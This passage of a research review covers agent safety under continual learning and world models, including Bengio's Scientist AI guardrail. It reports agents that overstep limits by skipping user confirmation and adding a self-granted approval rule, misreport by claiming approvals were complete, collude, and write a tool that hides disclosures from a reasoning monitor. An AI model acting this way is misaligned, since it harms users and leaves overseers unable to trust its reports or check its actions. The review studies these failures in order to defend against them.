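The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, though most of the increases on Agent-SafetyBench were only two or three points. With online memory, it rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level in runs of up to about 800 steps. Retrieving more entries at a time made GPT-4o even less safe.

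Adding memories lengthens the prompt, which can itself make a model behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues also tested extra system instructions of the same length in place of the memories. On BrowserART, five models averaged 41% unsafe outcomes without memory, 53% with online memory and 43% with the extra instructions, so most of the increase came from the content of the memories. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the memories describing how to complete tasks but never when to refuse them. For example, a note on how to light a stove is harmless in ordinary use, but it could help an agent follow a request to light one under a dish towel.

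Part of the increase, however, occurred because memory made the agents better able to carry out requests. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, happened mainly because the memory corrected the format of the agent's output. Before that, the agents had been safe only because they couldn't carry out the request. On BrowserART, the share was 0% to 17%.

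As a remedy, the researchers tried adding memories of refusing. They mixed experience from 50 harmful tasks into the harmless experience, using refusals, completed tasks or both. Completed harmful tasks made GPT-4o's behaviour on the web worse. Refusals largely prevented the increase in harmful behaviour, even when the memory also held completed harmful tasks. But GPT-4o then succeeded at fewer harmless tasks, evidently because a habit of refusing spreads beyond the cases that taught it, as a habit of acting does.

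*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) found similar failures in three newer models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model ran a simulated personal assistant that could rewrite its instructions, memory or tools after feedback on ordinary tasks. The agents that had learned failed 316 of 720 later safety tests, and the matching agents that had not learned failed none.

The second group's failure rate of zero is partly a product of the method, because the researchers searched for tests that the second group would pass and the first would fail. Across all the tasks the search tried, the first group failed 32% and the second failed 24%. Even that gap may be too large, since the search kept revising tasks to widen it. The study shows that harmless feedback can lead to harm, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Learning also raised the share of these later tasks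 that the agents completed from 36% to 47%.

### When breaking a rule pays

The experiments above did not reward agents for unsafe behaviour, but *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that could gain by abandoning what their training had taught them.

In one test, agents solved mathematics problems either by reasoning alone or with a coding tool, which carried an extra penalty of 0.5 points. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one. A small Qwen model trained to use the tool initially used it on 57% of hard problems. After five rounds of experience with easy problems, where avoiding the tool was sensible, the model wrongly avoided it on hard problems too. Its tool use on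 hard problems fell to 17%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%.

Another test had eight agents decide in each round whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and otherwise it shrank by 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had, so colluding raised an agent's expected capital whenever it was more likely than not to succeed. When success required four colluders, training against collusion cut its initial rate from 77% to 36%. But every agent could see the others' past choices and the outcomes, and in one run the number of trained agents colluding rose from five in the first round to seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and the agents usually stopped colluding.

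The spread through shared history is real, but the experiments used small models in toy games. The initial rates are consistent with a sample of only 56 decisions, from seven games with eight agents each. In the run described above, "collusion" meant sharing information, which an agent might not recognise as misconduct. The effects of training also lasted better in a third test, where agents bargained over a number. Agents trained to keep to their assigned side mostly did so for six rounds, while untrained agents increasingly gave in.

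In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) removed the language model and used a controller with 20 parameters to move a simulated body around a dish. Controllers lived longer near food, and when one died, a mutated copy of a surviving controller replaced it. They received no reward and no instruction to seek food. In the first of three worlds, the controllers that took over pushed constantly backwards, which happened to keep the body near the food. They did this without using the body's sensors, although Shkolnikov had expected them to learn to steer.

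So a process that keeps whatever survives can keep a strategy its designer did not intend. The controllers had no safety rules to abandon, so the experiment can't show that rules erode. Shkolnikov classifies that risk as implied by the mechanism but not demonstrated. Each condition in the experiment had only three independent runs. All the experiments took place entirely in simulation, so none of them measures how far agents in commercial use have drifted.

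### Facts, advice and aims

If the danger is that an agent's goals may change as it learns, a natural safeguard is to let it learn only facts about its environment.

Suppose the agent has to show each order to its user for confirmation before it pays. One day the confirmation page fails to load, the agent pays anyway, and nobody complains. It begins skipping the step. If one order in 200 contains a mistake that the user would have caught, there is a 78% chance that the next 50 orders will all go through without one. After those 50 orders, the agent could record any of the following:

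- **A fact about the site.** "Payment goes through without confirmation." This is true, and it belongs in a world model.
- **A fact about the consequences.** "Skipping confirmation does no harm." This is false, and 50 clean orders are weak evidence for it, since they are compatible with a mistake in up to 6% of orders.
- **Advice.** "Skip confirmation to save time."
- **An aim.** "Finishing orders matters more than asking."

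How easily developers can separate an agent's knowledge from its behavioural tendencies depends on where the agent stores what it learns. An agent like Dreamer has separate networks for predicting its surroundings and for choosing actions, so developers can update its predictions and lock its reward function. A language model's weights store knowledge and tendencies together. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a model whose developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style and found that it mentioned goblins more often. Memories stored as text are easier to sort. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish knowledge about a particular thing, such as a customer's billing record, from tendencies that affect behaviour in many situations, and a filter could admit only that kind of knowledge to memory.

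Such a filter would keep out the last two entries, but it would not protect the user. An agent that aims to complete orders and gives no weight to the user's consent can work out the same shortcut whenever it is in a hurry, if it knows that payment goes through without confirmation. The colluding agents apparently did something similar. Their reasoning referred to a true fact about the group, the number of others who had joined in the previous round. Their goal may have stayed the same, and they may have learned only that collusion was a good way to achieve it.

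The filter would also have trouble with the second entry, which is a claim about the environment and looks like legitimate knowledge. The agent's evidence for that claim comes only from harm it can see. A user who discovers three weeks later that a delivery address was wrong may never tell the agent.

The purpose of confirmation, however, is to leave the decision to the user, so even a long run of orders without errors is no evidence against it. The safest place for such a rule is outside anything the agent can rewrite, for example in a payment tool that rejects any order the user hasn't approved. Shkolnikov likewise proposes keeping authority and hard limits outside the part of an agent that adapts, though the experiment didn't test this. The approach works for rules that software can check, but not for decisions such as how much of a user's medical history to include in a message to a friend.

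Something similar happened in *SEABench*. Kimi K2.5 added a line to its own instructions telling it to "assume standard delegation thresholds" in situations that required approval. When the user later asked for a status update to a vendor, it wrote that internal approvals were complete on a contract worth $185,000 a year, without checking that anyone had approved it. Agents usually choose what to remember by ranking memories by task success, which won't remove such a rule because skipping approval helps to finish tasks. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this ranking favours successful memories whether or not they are safe.

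### Freezing, reading, undoing and testing

Freezing the agent would prevent all of this, but a frozen agent can also become unsafe. In Shkolnikov's third world, the sensor that indicated whether food lay to the left or the right suddenly reversed. Frozen controllers steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. Those that could still adapt recovered to more than 40% in all three runs. A frozen office agent would have the same problem if a software update put "Delete" where "Archive" used to be.

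This is a good argument for updating an agent's knowledge, since the meaning of a signal had changed, but a weaker one for letting the agent revise its aims. Frozen controllers often coped with other changes, such as weaker motors or a smaller food source, so an operator doesn't need to update an agent after every change in its surroundings.

People can also read a text memory and restore an earlier version. An overseer who read Kimi's line about approvals would see at once that it was a problem and could delete it. Das and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of the harm from changed tools. One agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, so the agent's reasoning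 could look harmless while the tool disclosed them.

Rollback can't undo what the agent has already done. The operator also has to know which update caused the problem, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that records showing this are not yet routine. Even comparing the paired agents in *SEABench* can trace a failure only to the learning process as a whole. Tracing it to a particular line of learned text would have required an agent that differed only in that line. Text is also easier to copy than weights, so a bad rule can reach other agents before anyone removes it from the first.

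The most promising safeguard is to test each update before it takes effect. Subramani and colleagues suggest a version of this for weight updates, in which the agent learns nothing from outputs that a monitor has rejected. Operators could also run a standard set of safety tests on the updated agent and discard the update if the agent does worse than before.

The amount of testing needed depends on how many agents learn separately. With 1,000 test scenarios, checking one shared update takes 1,000 runs a day, while checking a separate update for each of 10,000 customers takes 10 million. Sharing updates makes testing practical, but any mistake the tests miss reaches every customer.

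Small changes are hard to detect. An operator needs to test each version on about 2,300 scenarios to reliably detect that an update has raised the rate of unsafe actions from 1% to 2%. An update that adds a tenth of a percentage point will go unnoticed, and 100 such updates will raise the rate from 1% to 11%. The operator should therefore compare each new version with the one originally released, because comparisons with the previous version would never show the drift.

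The tests also cover only the agent's present state. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that small differences in early experience could grow into large differences in behaviour. Testing an agent with 100 different histories may reveal a failure, but it can't rule out failures with other histories. The researchers suggest designing agents whose development is easier to forecast, limiting how much an agent can learn between checks, and pausing or undoing its learning when forecasts become unreliable. How badly this sensitivity affects real agents is still unknown.

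### Rules for a system that changes

Most rules for advanced AI focus on what a model can do when its developer releases it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, expect continual learning to weaken this approach further. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, they explain that a model that was safe at release could become unsafe through ordinary use or because somebody deliberately feeds it bad data.

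Approval would have to cover the whole agent, including its memory, its tools and how it updates them. Two agents with identical weights can differ greatly in safety if only one is allowed to rewrite its own rules about approval. Approval would also need to expire after a certain amount of learning, so that the agent is inspected again.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to put agents through long stretches of simulated work with both ordinary and hostile users, pausing learning at intervals to test how the agent has changed. Testing every step of every customer's agent is impossible, so regulators would also need reports from actual use, as they do for the side effects of medicines. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires monitoring after release, and Vokinger and colleagues have proposed standard tests during use for medical devices that learn.

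Learning after deployment makes responsibility harder to assign. If an agent learns a dangerous shortcut in a customer's accounts department, its developer may never have seen the data it learned from, and the customer may not know how its memory works. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies whose systems add significantly to a model's abilities should do part of the testing, and that agents should have identifiers and limits on what they can access. They acknowledge that such rules could become box-ticking or favour large companies, and that many are not ready to use. Inspecting an agent's memory would also expose the private information in it.

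Regulators could limit the burden of testing by basing the requirements on what an agent is allowed to learn. Readable notes about where the buttons are on a website might need only an occasional check, while a change to the agent's weights, or to the rules for when it must ask permission, could require the same tests as a new release.

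## Models that explain: readable programs and Scientist AI

Anyone inspecting an agent will want to know the reasons for its predictions, which the predictions alone don't show. A prediction is correct if the event happens, but an explanation must also identify the event's cause and correctly state what would have happened without it.

*SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin, 2026) uses a fruit-catching game to show how a model can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. A basket is at position 208 and the score is 7. The player presses the right arrow, which normally moves the basket 40 steps, but the edge of the screen stops it at 240. There it touches an apple, the score rises to 8 and a penguin changes costume. A model that has learned "the right arrow changes the costume" would predict the costume change correctly. But that rule fails if the basket starts at 100, where pressing the arrow leaves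 the penguin as it was, or if an apple falls into a stationary basket, which changes the costume without a key press.

Seven frontier language models did badly on questions like these. When asked which events had led to a change, none scored noticeably above the 50% that a program would get by always answering "no event", and none gave even one complete causal chain. They also struggled to predict the values that an action would change. In some simple test games, the best score was 30 out of 100 when the models saw only the game's state, and 55 when they could also read the whole program. Running the program gives 100. An agent can therefore get much better explanations by running a readable program than by having a language model only read it.

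### A rule that answers "why" and "what if"

The relevant part of the game fits into a few lines of Python. This simplified version ignores height and counts the basket as touching an apple when they are less than 30 steps apart.

```python
def step(basket, apple, score, penguin, key):
    if key == "right":
        basket = min(basket + 40, 240)
    if abs(basket - apple) < 30:
        score = score + 1
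        penguin = "new costume"
    return basket, apple, score, penguin
```

Suppose the apple was at 240 and the penguin changed costume after a key press. If we rerun the step without the key press, the basket stays at 208, which is 32 away from the apple, and the costume doesn't change. The key press therefore made the difference. But with the apple at 220, the basket is already touching it, and the costume changes whether or not anyone presses the key. The condition in the fourth line explains both cases. The costume changes when the basket touches the apple, so the key press matters only when it causes that contact.

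If the basket had been at 100, the function would have moved it to 140, still 100 steps from the apple, and the score would have stayed at 7.

If the game involves chance, the rerun has to repeat the same random draws, so Lin fixes the random numbers. Otherwise the apple might drift somewhere else the second time, and that drift, rather than the key, could change the result.

### How an agent writes the rules itself

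Nobody gives the agent this function. It builds one in a loop:

1. The agent explores and records each transition, meaning what it observed, what it did and what followed.
2. A language model writes code that might account for the recordings.
3. The agent runs the code on every recorded situation and compares the output with what really happened.
4. The language model receives the mismatches and repairs the code.
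5. The agent plans by rollout in the code, acts, and goes back to the repair step when a prediction fails.

If the first draft simply added 40 to the basket's position, the press at 208 would reveal the mistake, because the code would return 248 instead of the recorded 240.

WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis introduced in 2024, was an early agent of this kind. It needed a ready-made description of the objects in its environment, and it assumed that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Later systems have tried to remove one or the other of these limitations.

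*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption that nothing happens by chance. Its system, OneLife, explores a version of the survival game Crafter in which zombies move partly at random and can kill the player. It gets one life, with no rewards and no goals. A language model directs the exploration to discover as many of the game's mechanics as possible, using only general information about what survival games contain, such as enemies and resources. Whenever something changes, a language model writes a small law with a precondition and an effect, for example that a zombie near the player probably steps towards them.

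Many of these laws are wrong, so OneLife gives each one a weight, θ. It combines the laws that apply to a situation like this:

p(v) ∝ Π φᵢ(v)^θᵢ

Here φᵢ(v) is the probability that law i assigns to outcome v. Suppose one law gives an 80% chance that the zombie steps left and a bad law gives 10%. With equal weights of 1, the combined chance is 31%. If the bad law's weight falls to 0.1, the combined chance rises to 76%. OneLife fits the weights to the recorded transitions, which pushes the weights of bad laws towards zero.

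Khan and colleagues tested whether OneLife's finished model could pick out the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where the others broke the game's rules. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, so it chose an impossible one about four times in five. Random guessing scored 8.5%, the weighting method from an earlier system called PoE-World 10.8%, and WorldCoder 0%. OneLife beat PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios. It did better at coarser choices between two plans, such as attacking zombies at once or making a sword first. In all three tests, the plan it rated higher in simulation also worked better in the real game. This is encouraging, though random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

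*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) drops the ready-made objects instead. Its agent receives the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-3 and has to write code that finds the objects as well as code for the rules. It keeps written notes of ideas too vague for code, and counts the effects each action has had on each type of object. ARC-AGI-3 is deterministic, so if clicking on a blue tile sometimes turns it red and sometimes does nothing, the agent must be overlooking some difference between the two cases. It then designs a test to find that difference.

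On the 25 public games, OPINE-World raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4% and that of GPT-5.5 from 0.5% to 84.3%. With Opus, OPINE-World scored 58.2% when the counts were removed. In nine games where one version got further than the other, the agent observed 920 distinct effects with the counts and 449 without them. The agent without the counts still wrote programs that reproduced 96% of the effects it had observed, so it lacked evidence rather than the ability to write down the rules.

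Courtis and colleagues also compared WorldCoder with OPINE-World on the simple grid puzzles WorldCoder was built for, using the same language model in both systems. In a puzzle with a locked door and a key, WorldCoder's first attempt took 2.45 times as many actions as necessary, compared with 1.06 times for OPINE-World's. On some harder puzzles, WorldCoder's planner found no solution in 24 hours of computing.

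### What the code contributes

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves more decisions to the language model, which chooses what to test, when to revise the program and how to search it. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Schema. It scored 58.7% in Claude Code, an ordinary programming harness where it could also write and run programs. The strongest models now score about as well on ARC-AGI-3 without Schema, so the more lasting result comes from removing Schema's parts one at a time, which Zeng and colleagues did with Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games.

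| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Does not check the program against the whole record | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Does not stop a plan when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Agents scored 14 points higher with a program than with prose notes. In one level of cn04, where pieces must fit together without overlapping, the agent with a program tried out arrangements in code and finished in 279 actions. The agent with prose notes kept going back over the rules and took 1,219 actions.

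Stopping at the first failed prediction made an even bigger difference, about 20 points. In another game, an agent without this safeguard assumed that it could use refuelling stations more than once. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that this was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Checking the whole record matters because a repair can break predictions that used to be correct. In a run without that check, one revision improved the program's predictions for the current level but cut its agreement with the full record from 97.7% to 65.2%.

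Schema also provides some of the better evidence that a world model in code can persist. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional puzzle world with 256 rooms, the agent worked out after about 2,600 actions that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops them. Roughly 25,000 actions later, it met a new ice maze. By then the harness had condensed the language model's context at least 20 times, but the rule was still in the program. The agent added the new room's layout and found a route of 38 actions, all of which went as predicted.

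### Programs that fit the record and are still wrong

If the basket had never been further right than 200 when the player pressed the arrow, the rules "add 40" and "add 40, but stop at 240" would both reproduce the record perfectly, though only the second is true. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect replay does not guarantee that the model is right about objects the agent has never visited.

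*PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by accepting a repair only if it improves predictions on recordings that the language model did not use to write the code. This catches programs that have memorized their examples, but not the missing edge of the screen if the basket never reaches the edge in either set of recordings.

A worse problem for explanation is that two programs can make the same prediction for every possible transition but imply different causes. The toy rule changes the costume when the basket touches the apple. Another program could change it whenever the score goes up. Contact raises the score in the same step, so both programs always return the same next state. But they imply different results if somebody disconnected the score counter. An agent that can only press arrow keys can't find out which is right, so its program will give a clear answer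 that might be false. The proof about general agents has the same limitation.

Randomness makes the repair step harder, because a mismatch no longer proves that the code is wrong. If a rule gives an attack a 70% chance of success and the attack fails, the rule may still be correct. OPINE-World has been tried only on deterministic games, and its designers expect random or continuous environments to require significant extensions.

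Environments described in ordinary language are also hard to capture in a program. A program for a text-based household has to track what is in each closed drawer and reproduce the sentence that describes it. Small changes of wording can make a correct rule look wrong. Across seven text environments, an agent that used PatchWorld's programs to look one step ahead succeeded 76.4% of the time on average. A version that also memorized exact wordings predicted the text more accurately but led to worse decisions.

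Camera images are even harder for readable programs to handle. Khan and colleagues had to rebuild Crafter so that it output its state as structured text. A program can easily include the rule that milk boils over after four minutes on a high flame, but something else has to find the milk in the image, and that will probably be a neural network that nobody can read.

### Scientist AI: theories without goals

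The agents above learn the rules of a game in order to win it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants an AI that works out explanations and has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. Its world model generates causal theories that could account for the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

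The proposal responds to a worry that either stage of a language model's training could leave it with goals that nobody chose. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate people, who want to survive and sometimes lie. In the second, it learns to give answers that people like.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train the system instead. Its core is now a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a given statement is true. The first step is to relabel the training data so that measurements and proofs are marked as facts and nearly everything else is marked as something somebody said. The Predictor has to estimate whether those claims are true.

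Suppose contractors say "the bridge is safe" about 95% of safe bridges and 90% of unsafe ones, and that half of the bridges are safe. A model that imitates contractors should say "the bridge is safe" about 92% of the time. When a contractor says a bridge is safe, the Predictor should put the probability that it is safe at 51%, because the contractor would probably have said the same about an unsafe bridge.

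A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is. These statements also serve as the explanation that people can read. The probabilities must be consistent with each other. If the Predictor gives a 90% chance that a beam is cracked, a 90% chance of collapse if it is and a 50% chance if it isn't, then the overall chance of collapse must be 86%. An answer of 30% would show that the stated reasons were not the real ones, and training penalizes such inconsistencies.

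Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make sure it does. Rewarding accurate forecasts of events that the forecaster can influence would encourage this. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of past data, so causing an event can't improve its score. It can still learn how one event leads to another, and it can forecast the effects of its own answers if asked.

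### A check on other agents

The first planned use is as a guardrail. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability of harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the risk is too high. The Predictor's own answers go through the same check. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, then a 30% chance that giving the user that estimate would lead to harm. The system compares the 30% with the risk of harm if it says nothing. If that risk were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system would withhold the answer.

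A guardrail without goals has no motive to let a bad action through, but it can still do so by mistake. The language world models that Imgrund and colleagues tested were biased towards predicting success, and nobody attributed that bias to a motive. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component, which needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

Bengio and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that is dangerous in a different way, by systematically hiding risks:

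chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. If a plot needed 20 of them, and an untrained Predictor gave each with an independent probability of 10%, only one Predictor in 10²⁰ would give all 20. They also argue that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm. Nobody has measured either number, and both arguments seem weaker for real neural networks, which use the same weights for every question, so a single flaw could make a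 network underestimate the danger of the same poison in all 20 answers.

*AI and World Models* (2026) had argued against the original proposal, saying that neural networks allow no tractable theory and so nobody could prove general results about a system made of them. The new theorem avoids this problem by not analysing any network. It treats training as a process that picks one Predictor from a huge range of possible ones, so its conclusion depends entirely on C and R. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, attacks through malicious inputs, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

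No complete Scientist AI exists to test yet. The 2026 paper specifies what relabelling the data must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models easily detected when the researchers had disturbed their internal activity, so a model might also be able to detect that it is in training. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

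### Can a predictor stay a predictor?

Anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then carrying out the action most likely to succeed. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic pointed out that an AI that only grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it grades highest.

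A co-author replied that powerful agents are worrying because of how their outputs get chosen. An agent whose goal is to get a door opened will tell a cautious guard one thing and a careless guard another, depending on what will get each to open it. A predictor gives both guards the same answer, because its answer depends on what is true and not on what the guards will do with it. This is a good defence of the predictor alone, but it doesn't cover a predictor combined with a loop that picks actions, because the combined system does aim at an outcome.

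Bengio no longer avoids that loop. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the world is demanding agents and that he intends to build one from the Predictor in this way, asking it about the user's goal and a safety goal together. He expects similar mathematics to guarantee the agent's safety, but the theorem published since then does not cover such agents. For now, the design's advantage is that the goal is in ordinary software, where people can read it, rather than in a network's weights.

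Even a system that only answers questions might give dangerous advice. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* notes that the best answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might be a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail would have to detect the danger in that plan.

An honest forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster publishes 5%, but a 90% chance if the forecaster publishes 90%, because depositors panic. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Bengio and colleagues propose having the Predictor estimate what would follow from each possible announcement, and having the surrounding software choose one by explicit rules, such as preferring the safer one. The Predictor then doesn't make the choice, but somebody still has to write the rule, and in this example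 the rule strongly affects the bank's chance of failing.

The practical objection is that a system that does not act may learn less. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the best way to do science is to go looking for information. The results from OPINE-World support this, since the agent that chose its experiments badly saw only half as many effects. People or a separate program can run experiments for Scientist AI and add the results to the data for the next round of training. But this is slow, because only the next version of the Predictor learns from those results, while an agent in an unfamiliar game revises its rules after a single surprise.

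Bengio told Wiblin that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models because it learns what is true instead of what people would say. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do. Training a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million. Its immediate goal is therefore to build a guardrail that attaches to other companies' existing models, as The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports.
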